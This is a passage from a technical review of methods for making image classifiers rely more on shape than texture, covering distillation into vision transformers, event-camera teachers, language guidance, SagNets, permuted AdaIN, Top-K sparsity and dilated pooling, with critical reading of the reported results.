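| Five kinds of blur | 70.89 | 72.82 | 71.74 | 70.91 |

The contrastive loss raised accuracy by 1.37 points on clean images but by only 0.80 points on corrupted ones. The network trained with it therefore lost more accuracy under corruption than the ordinary network did, so the result is not evidence of reduced texture reliance.

The frequency loss lowered clean accuracy by 0.59 points, despite the paper's claim that neither method degrades it. It improved accuracy on blurred images, as expected from a loss that compares images with smoothed copies. Accuracy barely changed on three of the four kinds of noise, although filters that ignore fine detail should resist noise. On impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, it fell from 53.44% to 45.91%. InfoDrop improved accuracy on noisy images and reduced it on blurred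 ones.

All the differences between the two losses and ordinary training are small enough that repeated runs would help, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. The ordinary network's 84.8% accuracy is also low for CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues' ordinary network reached 94.6%, and Wang, Ge and colleagues' reached about 92%. An extra loss may help an undertrained network for reasons unrelated to shape. Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias, but they plan to test their networks on stylized images.

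## Distilling shape-biased teachers into vision transformers and other students

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher network. Unlike the penalty methods, it doesn't require a definition of texture. If the teacher is biased toward shape, the student may learn some of that bias. The student can also train on ordinary photographs, unlike a network trained only on stylized images.

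### Soft labels

The usual loss adds a term for the teacher to ordinary cross-entropy. In the notation of Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, it is

L = γ · L_CE − α · τ² · Σⱼ pⱼ(teacher, τ) · log pⱼ(student, τ)

L_CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label, and γ and α set the weights of the two terms. The sum runs over all classes. pⱼ(·, τ) is the probability a network gives to class j after dividing all its scores by a temperature τ.

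Suppose a teacher's scores for a cat photograph are 4 for cat, 2 for lynx and 0 for elephant, with no other classes. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At τ = 3 they are 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15, so the student gets much more information about the classes that came second and third. A higher temperature also shrinks the gradient, and multiplying the loss by τ² roughly restores it.

This list of probabilities is a soft label, while a hard label keeps only the most probable class. A teacher's preference for texture or shape is most likely to show in the smaller probabilities, since a texture-biased teacher might give some probability to animals with similar fur and a shape-biased one to animals with a similar outline.

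### The shape token

The best-known use of a shape-biased teacher involves a vision transformer. This kind of network typically cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and turns every patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, self-attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the others, so distant parts of an object can affect each other from the first layer. The weights depend on what the tokens contain.

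The transformer also has a class token, an extra learned input that starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches. A linear classifier turns the token's final value into class scores.

In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) added a second learned input, the distillation token, to their vision transformer, DeiT. This token passes through the same layers as the class token but has its own classifier, which learns to match a teacher, typically a CNN.

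In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) kept this design but used the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on SIN as the teacher. They called the second input a shape token. According to the instructions for their code, the student trains on ordinary ImageNet photographs with DeiT's distillation mechanism, so it doesn't need stylized images.

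In DeiT's hard-label version, the loss for each photograph is

L = ½ · CE(p_class, y) + ½ · CE(p_shape, y_teacher)

CE is cross-entropy, p_class and p_shape are the probabilities from the two classifiers, y is the correct label, and y_teacher is the teacher's top answer for the same photograph. If the teacher mistakes a tabby cat for a lynx, the class token trains towards "tabby" and the shape token towards "lynx". DeiT also has a soft-label version, which compares the teacher's and student's full lists of probabilities. Naseer and colleagues mention soft labels when they introduce distillation but don't write out their loss, so it's unclear which version they used.

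The teacher is only 60.2% accurate on ordinary validation photographs, so a substantial share of the shape token's targets are probably wrong.

### Accuracy and shape bias of the two tokens

Naseer and colleagues trained two sizes of DeiT. DeiT-S has 22 million parameters, about as many as a ResNet-50, and DeiT-T has roughly a quarter of that.

| Network | Training | Token | Clean accuracy (%) | Shape bias (%) |
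|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | SIN only | Class | 40.5 | 87 |
| DeiT-T | Distilled | Class | 71.8 | 35 |
| DeiT-T | Distilled | Shape | 63.4 | 44 |
| DeiT-S | SIN only | Class | 52.5 | 93 |
| DeiT-S | Distilled | Class | 75.3 | 39 |
| DeiT-S | Distilled | Shape | 67.7 | 47 |

DeiT-S trained on SIN alone comes close to the human shape bias of 95.9%, but it recognizes barely half of the ordinary photographs, fewer than the SIN-trained ResNet-50. The training recipe may explain part of this lower accuracy. Vision transformers normally train with heavy data augmentation, but Naseer and colleagues left it out for the SIN networks because it destroyed shape information in the stylized images and made training unstable.

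Distillation avoids most of the loss in accuracy. Ordinary DeiT-T and DeiT-S reach about 72.2% and 79.8%, so the distilled class tokens are 0.4 and 4.5 points behind. It's hard to say why the larger network loses so much more. Wrong targets for the shape token might lower the class token's accuracy, since both tokens share the same layers. But Naseer and colleagues give few details of how they trained the distilled networks, and a shorter or weaker training recipe could also explain the gap. The comparison lacks a control, a DeiT-S distilled in exactly the same way from an ordinary ResNet-50.

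Even the shape token has a shape bias below 50%, so it still favours texture, while its teacher's shape bias is 81%. The shape token is also more accurate than its teacher on ordinary photographs, by 7.5 points in DeiT-S. It evidently does not copy the teacher closely, which is not very surprising because the class token trains the shared layers to use whatever predicts the correct label, including texture.

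It is also unclear how much of the shape bias comes from distillation. Naseer and colleagues found that ordinary vision transformers already have a higher shape bias than CNNs of similar size. They say distillation raises it further, but their table doesn't include an ordinary DeiT for comparison.

### What the two tokens encode

The class and shape tokens end up with different contents. Naseer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between their final values, averaged over the validation photographs, where 1 means that two tokens point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.35 in DeiT-T and 0.68 in DeiT-S. The class and distillation tokens of an ordinary distilled DeiT had similarities of 0.96 and 0.94.

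They take this as confirmation that the tokens model distinct features, but the numbers are also consistent with a simpler explanation. A good ordinary teacher mostly gives the correct label, so both tokens of an ordinary DeiT have nearly the same target. The SIN-trained teacher often gives a different label, and two tokens with different targets should diverge whatever features they use. The similarity between the tokens also doesn't track their difference in shape bias. The tokens are much further apart in DeiT-T than in DeiT-S, but the gap in shape bias is almost the same, at 9 and 8 points.

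Distillation had a clearer effect on where the networks' attention falls. Naseer and colleagues turned the attention maps into masks that separate an object from its background, and compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines from PASCAL VOC. The Jaccard index is the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together, given here as a percentage:

| Network | Ordinary training | SIN only | Distilled |
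|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 32.2 | 29.4 | 40.0 |
| DeiT-S | 29.2 | 37.5 | 42.0 |

A DeiT-T with random weights scores 19.6. The distilled networks score highest at both sizes, although none of the networks trained on object outlines. Naseer and colleagues conclude that promoting shape bias helps the network locate the object.

That doesn't quite follow from the table. The SIN-only DeiT-T has a shape bias of 87% but produces worse masks than the ordinary network, while the distilled DeiT-T produces much better ones with a shape bias of 35% at its class token. Distillation seems to improve the masks, but shape bias may not be the reason. Again, a network distilled from an ordinary teacher would help settle this.

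Results from patch shuffling are also mixed. Ordinary DeiTs kept more of their accuracy on shuffled images than CNNs did. This would usually suggest that DeiTs rely more on texture, yet they have a higher shape bias than CNNs. After training on SIN, DeiTs lost about as much accuracy on shuffled images as a SIN-trained ResNet-50, or more.

### One network with two readouts

A single distilled DeiT makes two predictions for each image, one from its class token and one from its shape token, with different biases. Users can take the class token's prediction for accuracy on ordinary photographs and try the shape token's for sketches. Producing both takes hardly more computation than producing one, because the tokens share all the layers.

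Having both a class token and a shape token is useful, but the network doesn't provide a rule for choosing between them. In DeiT-S, moving from the class token to the shape token lowers clean accuracy by 7.6 points and raises shape bias by 8. If photographs and drawings are mixed together, the user needs a way to choose a token for each image.

The obvious alternative is to average the two tokens' predictions. Suppose that for the elephant-skinned cat the class token gives 0.60 to elephant and 0.30 to cat, while the shape token gives 0.35 to elephant and 0.55 to cat. The averages are 0.475 for elephant and 0.425 for cat, so the prediction still follows the texture. Giving the shape token enough extra weight would reverse the result, but the model would probably also lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs. Naseer and colleagues leave how to combine the tokens to future work.

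Disagreement between the tokens could also signal that shape and texture conflict, but it would raise many false alarms. Given their accuracies, the two tokens of DeiT-S must disagree on at least 7.6% of ordinary validation photographs, and probably on more.

*Co-Advise Cross Inductive Bias Distillation* (2022) extends the idea of separate tokens to several teachers. It assigns each token its own teacher, and the teachers have different built-in biases even though they were trained on the same dataset. A small transformer trained this way reached 82.7% on ImageNet, so giving tokens different teachers need not lower clean accuracy, at least when all the teachers had access to texture.

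### Whether a preference can pass through labels

Distillation on photographs may not transfer shape bias. In most photographs the shape and the texture belong to the same object, so a teacher makes much the same predictions whether it relies on shape or texture.

Ojha and colleagues use a linear classifier with m inputs to explain why distillation can transfer more than the teacher's answers. To label examples correctly, a student only needs scores on the right side of zero, which many different weightings achieve. But if it matches the teacher's exact scores on m + 1 suitably independent examples, it must have the same weights and bias as the teacher.

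The independence condition matters greatly for shape and texture. A toy classifier could have two inputs, s for how elephant-like the outline is and t for how elephant-like the skin is. The teacher relies more on shape and computes 0.8s + 0.2t, while a student that relies more on texture computes 0.2s + 0.8t.

| Photograph | s | t | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical elephant | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
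| Typical non-elephant | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Elephant covered in mud | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The student's scores match the teacher's exactly on the first two photographs, even though the student favors texture and the teacher favors shape. Their scores differ only on the muddy elephant, so only that photograph can train the student to rely more on shape. A hard label would not help even there, because both scores are positive and both models answer "elephant". Soft labels should therefore transfer shape bias better than hard ones, and the transfer should depend on how often shape and texture give different evidence in the training photographs.

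Real networks are not linear, so Ojha and colleagues tested several kinds of transfer. The most informative experiment concerns colour. They trained a ResNet-50 teacher on images with random colour changes, then distilled it into a ResNet-18 that never received such images. They measured how often each network gave the same answer before and after a colour change:

| Network | Same answer (%) |
|---|---|
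| Teacher | 92.5 |
| ResNet-18 without distillation | 71.3 |
| ResNet-18 distilled with soft labels | 82.1 |
| ResNet-18 distilled with a contrastive loss | 79.5 |

Soft labels closed about half of the gap between student and teacher. The contrastive loss, which pulls together the two networks' features for the same image, closed about 40%. When Ojha and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that had not been trained on colour changes, the students' scores dropped considerably. The students must therefore have learned invariance to colour from the original teacher, since distillation in general can't explain the improvement.

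A third method, which matches features in a middle layer, was ineffective here, but results improved when Ojha and colleagues matched deeper layers. They suggest that matching a middle layer still allows the rest of the student to differ from the teacher.

They also tested shape bias directly by distilling a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images into a ResNet-18. They report that shape or texture bias can pass from teacher to student, but that some distillation methods transfer it better than others. This supports the idea behind the shape token, although the students were CNNs and the token is part of a transformer.

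Students' predictions also matched their teachers' more often on kinds of images absent from training, including sketches, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. With a VGG-19 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, agreement on edge drawings rose from 12% to at least 30% under some of the methods. Agreement includes shared mistakes, so this is evidence that students imitate their teachers, but not necessarily that they recognize shapes better.

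Transfer from a transformer to a CNN was weaker. A ResNet-18 distilled from a small transformer became only somewhat less sensitive to colour. Ojha and colleagues also made adversarial images to fool each teacher and tried them on the students. Of the images that fooled a ResNet-50, 44.2% also fooled an ordinary ResNet-18, and 48% to 52% fooled a distilled one. When the teacher was a vision transformer, distillation made no clear difference. They attribute this to differences between the two architectures. If they are right, a transformer with a high shape bias may be a poor teacher for a CNN.

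### A teacher trained on event-camera recordings

The teacher and student can use different kinds of images. *The Shape of Events* trained its teacher on recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel. Edges produce a signal when the camera or the object moves, while an evenly lit wall produces none, so the recordings show contours more reliably than texture.

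The teacher is a ResNet-34 trained on N-ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs displayed on a monitor and filmed with an event camera. Every recording therefore has a matching photograph. The student, another ResNet-34, receives the photograph while the teacher receives the recording. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(y, p_s(x_strong)) + α · T² · KL(p_t(x_event), p_s(x_weak))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities p_s are from the teacher's p_t. It differs from the sum in the earlier formula only by an amount that does not depend on the student. x_strong and x_weak are heavily and lightly augmented copies of the photograph, and the temperature T is 3. The main student used α = 0.2, which mixes correct labels with the teacher's, while a second student used α = 1, which relies on the teacher's alone.

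With mixed labels, shape bias rose from 21.2% to 37.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. With the teacher's labels alone, clean accuracy was 53.5%. Both students moved substantially towards shape on the cue-conflict images, and both lost accuracy faster than the ordinary network as the shuffled patches got smaller. The agreement between the two measures makes the result more convincing, although a shape bias of 37.5% is still a preference for texture.

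#### Weak teachers and lost accuracy

Shape bias may not be the cause of the 4.2-point loss, because the event teacher classifies only 48.43% of the N-ImageNet validation recordings correctly. A student trained on the teacher's labels alone inherits many of its mistakes, which probably accounts for most of the drop to 53.5%.

Two other teachers in the study help separate the causes. One was trained on edge maps that the Canny algorithm extracts from photographs. The other was trained on imitation event data made from the difference between two altered views of the same photograph. Their students used the same distillation settings as the main event student.

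| Teacher's images | Teacher accuracy (%) | Student clean accuracy (%) | Student accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 73.9 | 23.7 |
| Event recordings | 48.4 | 69.7 | 28.1 |
| Edge maps | 55.8 | 71.1 | 27.9 |
| Imitation events | 64.5 | 71.8 | 20.5 |

The students' clean accuracy follows the teachers' accuracy. The student of the imitation-event teacher lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy and also got worse at sketches, so its loss did not come with better shape recognition. The edge-map student matched the event student on sketches but lost less clean accuracy. A weak teacher therefore seems to explain much of the event student's loss.

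Three students, each from a single training run, are too few to be sure. The edge-map student's shape bias was also only 27.0%, well below the event student's, so some of the remaining difference in accuracy could arise because preferring shape lowers accuracy. A teacher trained on ordinary photographs but stopped at 48% accuracy would give a cleaner comparison.

With longer training and stronger augmentation, the ordinary network reached 75.9% accuracy and the event student 70.8%, which widened the gap from 4.2 to 5.1 points. The student's advantage on sketches shrank from 4.4 points to 2.0, so a good training recipe evidently provides some of the same benefit as the event teacher.

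#### Controls for colour

Event recordings contain no colour, so a student might favour shape merely because it has learned to ignore colour. The event student did become less dependent on colour. Its accuracy fell by 5.1 points on greyscale photographs, to 64.6%, while the ordinary network's fell by 11.5 points, to 62.4%.

As controls, the researchers distilled three more students from teachers trained on ordinary photographs, greyscale photographs and pure black-and-white images. The event student resisted weak adversarial attacks better than all three, so the researchers conclude that its bias is not just the result of removing colour.

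This comparison measures accuracy under attack rather than shape bias, and a network can resist small pixel changes for reasons that have little to do with outlines. The three control students also trained at less than half the event student's learning rate, which could affect the result. The edge-map teacher is a more useful comparison. Edge maps also lack colour, but its student reached a shape bias of only 27.0%, so missing colour alone is unlikely to explain the event student's 37.5%.

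#### Comparison with stylized images

The study also includes a ResNet-34 trained on ordinary and stylized images together, with correct labels and no teacher. It reached 72.2% on clean photographs and 30.8% on sketches, both higher than the event student's scores. On these numbers, stylized co-training is the better choice if the main goals are keeping clean accuracy and recognizing drawings.

Event distillation did better than co-training on new tasks. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen features for 19 other datasets. The event student's average accuracy was 1.6 points above the ordinary network's, with large gains on small images and digits. The co-trained network's average was 0.9 points below the ordinary network's, and it did worse on 12 of the 19 datasets.

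*The Shape of Events* discounts the co-trained network's results on cue-conflict images because, it says, the same style-transfer procedure produced both those images and SIN. In fact, Geirhos and colleagues deliberately used a different algorithm for the test images. Some caution is still reasonable because both sets share the general look of stylized pictures.

The event method increased shape bias in all five CNN designs tested, including VGG-16 and ConvNeXt. The researchers did not test it on vision transformers.

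### Class descriptions as a training signal

A language model can also supply extra targets for an image classifier. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this with written descriptions of the classes. They kept the language model fixed and compared two ways of using it.

Explicit guidance adds a loss that compares two tables of similarities:

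L = L_CE + λ · (1/N²) · ‖S_v − S_l‖²

S_v contains the cosine similarity between the visual features of every pair of images in a batch of N. S_l contains the similarity between the descriptions of each pair's classes. If the descriptions of "tiger" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.7, but the network's features for a tiger photograph and a cat photograph have a similarity of 0.3, the loss pulls the two sets of features closer. The user can discard the language model after training.

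This approach resembles distillation, but the signal is much coarser. A teacher network produces a target for each photograph, whereas the language model gives every tiger the same target, even if one is muddy or half hidden. Descriptions can also mention stripes and fur, so the loss doesn't specifically favour shape.

Implicit guidance inserts the fixed layers of a language model between the image network and its classifier. Trainable layers on either side convert the features to the language model's size and back. Gowda and colleagues suggest that the language layers filter the visual features through attention. That explanation can't be right in any simple sense for the ResNet they describe, because each image enters the language model as a single token. Self-attention gives a lone token all the weight, so the layers act as a fixed transformation of the features.

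Most of the tests used TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes:

| Training (accuracy, %) | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-100, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.73 | 71.46 | 54.77 |
| Explicit guidance | 65.63 | 80.56 | 56.16 |
| Implicit guidance | 60.02 | 72.37 | 55.06 |

Explicit guidance improved clean accuracy by 6.9 and 9.1 points in the two CNNs but helped the transformer much less. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy by only 0.3 points, while implicit guidance lowered accuracy from 94.84% to 93.41%. Gowda and colleagues did not train on the full ImageNet.

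To test texture reliance, they stylized TinyImageNet at three strengths and built their own cue-conflict images from it. Both kinds of guidance made the network more accurate on the stylized images and shifted its answers on the conflict images towards shape. They present these results only in charts, so the size of the shift is hard to compare with other methods. An explicitly guided network is also more accurate on unstylized images, which may explain some of its advantage on stylized ones.

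It is also uncertain whether the language is responsible for the gains. Gowda and colleagues tested this on face photographs in which hair colour misleadingly predicted gender during training. Accuracy was 61.3% with ordinary training and 72.1% with explicit guidance. Replacing the language model's weights with random numbers still gave 67.3%, more than half of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, random weights lowered accuracy to 91.1%, below ordinary training. They did not run this control on the texture tests, so they did not establish whether the shift towards shape depends on what the descriptions mean.

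## Changes to normalization, activations and pooling

Some methods change the signals that pass between a network's layers by swapping channel statistics between images, keeping only the strongest activations, or spacing out the positions that a pooling layer compares. Distillation and loss penalties, by contrast, mostly leave the layers unchanged.

### What channel statistics carry

The channel means and standard deviations that AdaIN swaps measure how much of a feature an image contains, but not where it is. For example, an elephant photograph has a high mean in a channel that responds to wrinkles, regardless of where the wrinkles appear.

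These channel statistics describe texture only partly. *Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020) tested this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Swapping the statistics of two images inside the encoder gave the first image the colours and overall appearance of the second but kept the first image's fine detail. A slower style-transfer algorithm, which also matches correlations between channels, changed the fine detail too and gave a cat the texture of elephant skin. Swapping statistics only rescales and shifts each feature map, so a pattern such as fur can remain in it.

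The information in a layer's statistics also depends on the layer's depth. *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) cites work on image generation in which early layers encoded colour and fine texture, while later layers encoded coarse texture and global structure. Statistics from late layers may therefore carry some information about the object itself.

### SagNets

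Nam and colleagues built Style-Agnostic Networks (SagNets) to make a CNN less dependent on these statistics. They split an ordinary CNN into a feature extractor (the first few stages) and a content branch (the remaining layers). During training they add a style branch with the same structure as the content branch.

The content branch receives features with randomized style. If z stands for the features of a training image and z′ for those of another image in the batch, the program computes

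μ̂ = α · μ(z) + (1 − α) · μ(z′)

σ̂ = α · σ(z) + (1 − α) · σ(z′)

SR(z, z′) = σ̂ · (z − μ(z)) / σ(z) + μ̂

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the first image, and mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in the second. With α = 0.25, the new mean is 8 and the new standard deviation 2.5, so a response of 4 becomes 2 × 2.5 + 8 = 13. The label remains that of the first image, which makes the channel statistics unreliable evidence for it.

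The style branch receives the opposite mixture, the layout of z′ with the statistics of z:

CR(z, z′) = σ(z) · (z′ − μ(z′)) / σ(z′) + μ(z)

Its label is also that of the first image. For example, it might receive the layout of a car with the channel statistics of an elephant, and have to answer "elephant". It can do this only by learning which statistics go with which class. The feature extractor then learns to make those statistics useless, by minimizing

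L_adv = −λ · (1/K) · Σₖ log G_s(CR(z, z′))ₖ

K is the number of classes and G_s(·)ₖ is the probability that the style branch gives to class k. The loss is lowest when the style branch gives every class the same probability. Gradient reversal has a similar aim, but it keeps pushing the extractor to make the branch more confidently wrong. Nam and colleagues found the uniform target more stable. They apply this loss only to the learned scales and shifts in the extractor's normalization layers, so it can rescale or shift a channel but does not directly change the filters.

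At test time, the network drops the style branch and the randomization. The remaining extractor and content branch form the original CNN, with no extra parameters or computation.

#### Results on drawings and photographs

Nam and colleagues tested each part of the method on PACS with a ResNet-18, training on three domains and testing on the fourth:

| Training (accuracy, %) | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Photographs | Average |
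|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.12 | 75.10 | 68.43 | 95.37 | 79.26 |
| Adversarial style branch only | 78.86 | 77.05 | 73.28 | 95.43 | 81.15 |
| Style randomization only | 82.94 | 76.73 | 74.74 | 95.07 | 82.37 |
| Both | 83.58 | 77.66 | 76.30 | 95.47 | 83.25 |

Style randomization accounts for most of the gain, and the adversarial branch adds another 0.9 points. The gain is larger when training uses only photographs, with accuracy rising from 29.1% to 40.7% on sketches and from 23.6% to 35.1% on cartoons.

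The PACS gains may be slightly overstated, because Nam and colleagues appear to have used accuracy on the test domains to choose λ and the position of the randomization. With the same settings, average accuracy rose less on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, from 60.82% to 62.34%.

When both were trained on 16 broad ImageNet categories, SagNets gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers on cue-conflict images than an ordinary ResNet-18. The shape bias rose steadily with λ, although the paper shows this only in charts. Accuracy on PACS, however, peaked at about λ = 0.1 and then fell.

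Nam and colleagues did not report accuracy on full ImageNet. However, their experiments on DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, suggest that SagNets reduce accuracy on photographs. The networks learned from one domain plus one or three labelled examples per class from another. Adding SagNets raised accuracy by 3.3 to 7.7 points in all 12 comparisons from photographs to sketches. It lowered accuracy by up to 1.8 points in 10 of the 12 comparisons from paintings to photographs. One would expect this if the method removes information that helps with photographs.

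### Permuted AdaIN

Nuriel and colleagues' method, permuted AdaIN (pAdaIN), adds no branch or loss. After a convolutional layer and before batch normalization, it shuffles the channel statistics among the images in a batch, so that each image gets the complete statistics of a randomly chosen partner. Each layer does this independently with probability p = 0.01. The paper's formula reverses the shuffle and no-shuffle cases, but the abstract and experiments fit this reading. ResNet-50 has 53 convolutional layers, so about 41% of training batches have their statistics shuffled at least once.

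Batch normalization does not undo the swap. Suppose a batch has two images, and a channel's mean is 2 in the first and 10 in the second. The batch mean is 6 with or without the swap. Subtracting 6 after the swap leaves the channel with a mean of 4 in the first image and −4 in the second, instead of −4 and 4.

The program also treats the partner's statistics as constants during backpropagation, so one image's loss does not affect another image's features. It makes no swaps at test time.

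The accuracy of pAdaIN depends heavily on the source of the statistics. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a ResNet-18 reached 76.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 77.8% with pAdaIN. Accuracy fell to 68.0% when the same pairing was used at every layer, and to 57.3% when random numbers replaced the partner image's statistics.

#### Better accuracy, but little change in shape bias

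On ImageNet, pAdaIN raised clean accuracy from 77.1% to 77.7% for ResNet-50, from 78.1% to 78.8% for ResNet-101 and from 78.3% to 79.1% for ResNet-152. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 26.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 24.4% to 26.9% on a set of 160 edge drawings, though the second gain is only four more correct answers.

The network did not become noticeably less dependent on texture. In ResNet-50, shape bias rose slightly at p = 0.001, was no lower than normal at p = 0.01, and fell at higher values. Nuriel and colleagues also froze the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to recognize 64 kinds of surface. Its accuracy peaked at p = 0.01, which also gave the best ImageNet accuracy. In the same test, the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both ordinary and stylized images scored 88.7%, slightly below an ordinary network's 89.2%.

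Nuriel and colleagues therefore distinguish global image statistics, such as brightness, contrast and overall colour, from texture. This distinction fits their autoencoder experiment. It also means that better accuracy on sketches need not come from a preference for shape, since a network that depends less on colour should also do better on black-and-white drawings.

The corruption results are harder to interpret. mCE fell from 76.7 to 72.8, but 76.7 is also the published score of an older ResNet-50, so the baseline may be a weaker network than the one with 77.1% clean accuracy. Nuriel and colleagues say that pAdaIN helps least with noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression because these mainly alter fine detail. Their ImageNet-C results support this only for noise. The largest improvement was on pixelation, where the error score fell from 77 to 66, and results improved slightly more on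 blur than on weather corruptions.

SagNets and pAdaIN both replace channel statistics, but only SagNets raise shape bias, and the reason is not obvious. SagNets randomize every batch at one fairly deep point and add an adversarial loss, whereas pAdaIN makes occasional swaps throughout the network. Swapping more often does not seem to be enough by itself to raise shape bias, which fell when Nuriel and colleagues increased p, the probability of a swap.

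### Keeping only the strongest activations

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, removed weak activations instead of changing the statistics. Their Top-K layer ranks the activations in each channel by absolute value, keeps the largest K and sets the rest to zero. K is usually a percentage, so with K = 20% the layer keeps 39 of the 196 activations in a 14 × 14 feature map. Unlike dropout, the layer follows a fixed rule and remains in place at test time.

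The idea comes from the visual cortex of monkeys, where only a few neurons respond strongly to any one picture. It may favour shape because it limits large areas of texture more than small, distinctive parts. For example, a channel that responds to elephant skin might be active at 150 of the 196 positions and would lose 111 of them, while a channel that responds to an eye might be active at only four and would keep them all.

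Li, Li and colleagues looked for direct evidence by generating images that matched either the strong or the weak activations of VGG-16. Images matched to the strong activations showed the main structures of a scene without the details, while those matched to the weak activations showed local texture. The evidence is a handful of example pictures, with no measure of how often this holds.

#### Pretrained networks

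Adding Top-K to pretrained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks raised their shape bias without further training. According to the paper's charts, their shape bias with K at 10% or 20% matched or exceeded that of the vision transformers in the comparison. For a few classes, such as bottle and clock, it reached the human level at the best setting of K, although results varied widely between classes.

The main paper does not give the altered networks' clean accuracy or their separate counts of shape and texture answers. Removing 80% or 90% of the activations in a network trained with all of them could easily cause many errors that are not included in the shape bias.

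#### Training with Top-K

The training experiment does include clean accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 three times on each of two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with a Top-K layer (K = 20%) after the second block. They tested the networks on ordinary images and on copies stylized with AdaIN. The values after ± show the variation between runs:

| Training (accuracy, %) | Subset 1, ordinary | Subset 1, stylized | Subset 2, ordinary | Subset 2, stylized |
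|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8 ± 0.5 | 49.3 ± 1.5 | 81.3 ± 1.7 | 52.4 ± 2.2 |
| Top-K | 89.4 ± 0.6 | 55.4 ± 0.8 | 83.4 ± 0.9 | 59.7 ± 0.6 |
| Top-K, values replaced by their mean | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 56.8 ± 1.7 | 75.5 ± 2.5 | 53.1 ± 1.0 |

Top-K improved accuracy by 6.1 and 7.3 points on stylized images and by 1.6 and 2.1 points on ordinary ones, so better general accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gain on stylized images.

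The last row comes from a version that replaces all the surviving values in a channel with their average, so the next layer receives the positions of the channel's strong responses but not their individual strengths. This version was still at least as accurate on stylized images as an ordinarily trained network, so the positions evidently carry a lot of information about shape. Its lower accuracy on ordinary images shows that the exact values matter too.

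It is unclear whether these gains would carry over to full ImageNet, because Li, Li and colleagues chose categories with visibly different shapes. The training sets were also small, so Top-K may have helped by reducing overfitting.

### Spacing out the pooled positions

A max-pooling layer keeps the largest response in each small window of a feature map. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) changed only the spacing of the positions in that window. A 3 × 3 window with the usual dilation of 1 covers nine neighbouring positions. A dilation of 2 places them two steps apart, so they span a 5 × 5 area.

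The tested network, ResNeXt-50, has a single max-pooling layer near the input. Giving this layer a dilation of 2 widens the area that affects each pooled value from 11 to 15 pixels across, which is far too small to contain the outline of most objects. Because the pooling window moves two positions at a time, the dilated window also lands only on every second row and column, and the network never uses three quarters of the first layer's responses. Some of the effect may therefore come from losing fine detail, not from combining information over a wider area.

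Sawada and colleagues froze all convolutional weights and trained only the final classification layer. This takes little compute and suits small datasets, but the frozen filters do not adapt to the new pooling.

#### Measuring how much a dataset depends on shape

The January 2026 paper also proposes a way to predict which datasets will benefit. It smooths the brightness channel of each image with a method that removes small variations but preserves strong edges, then compares the original with the smoothed copy using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The average over the dataset is called L0-SSIM. Sketches change little under smoothing and score close to 1, while images full of fine texture score lower.

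The score measures how much fine detail the images contain, but not whether that detail helps predict the labels. Photographs of chairs on patterned carpets would get a low score even if the labels depended only on the chairs' outlines.

Sawada and colleagues tested six small datasets with five-fold cross-validation. They also tested an existing network with a dilation of 3 in its 3 × 3 convolutions, which had trained on ImageNet in that form:

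| Dataset | L0-SSIM | Ordinary (accuracy, %) | Dilated pooling (accuracy, %) | Dilated convolutions (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Silhouettes (MPEG-7) | 0.989 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Traffic signs (BTSD) | 0.810 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.709 | 46.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5 | 58.7 | 45.0 |

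Sawada and colleagues recommend dilated pooling for datasets with an L0-SSIM score above 0.8, but it improved accuracy on only two of the four such datasets. The gains were 0.5 points on silhouettes and 1.7 on traffic signs, or about 7 and 16 images, and the paper gives no measure of chance variation. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points on sketches and 1.6 on anime faces. L0-SSIM was a better predictor of gains for the network with dilated convolutions, which improved accuracy on all four datasets.

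The 12.8-point drop on dog breeds is much larger than any of the gains. Sawada and colleagues interpret it as a sign of reduced reliance on texture. This is plausible because breeds often differ in their coats, but the mismatch between the frozen filters and the new pooling could also have lowered accuracy. The paper does not include a test on cue-conflict images, which would help to separate the two explanations.

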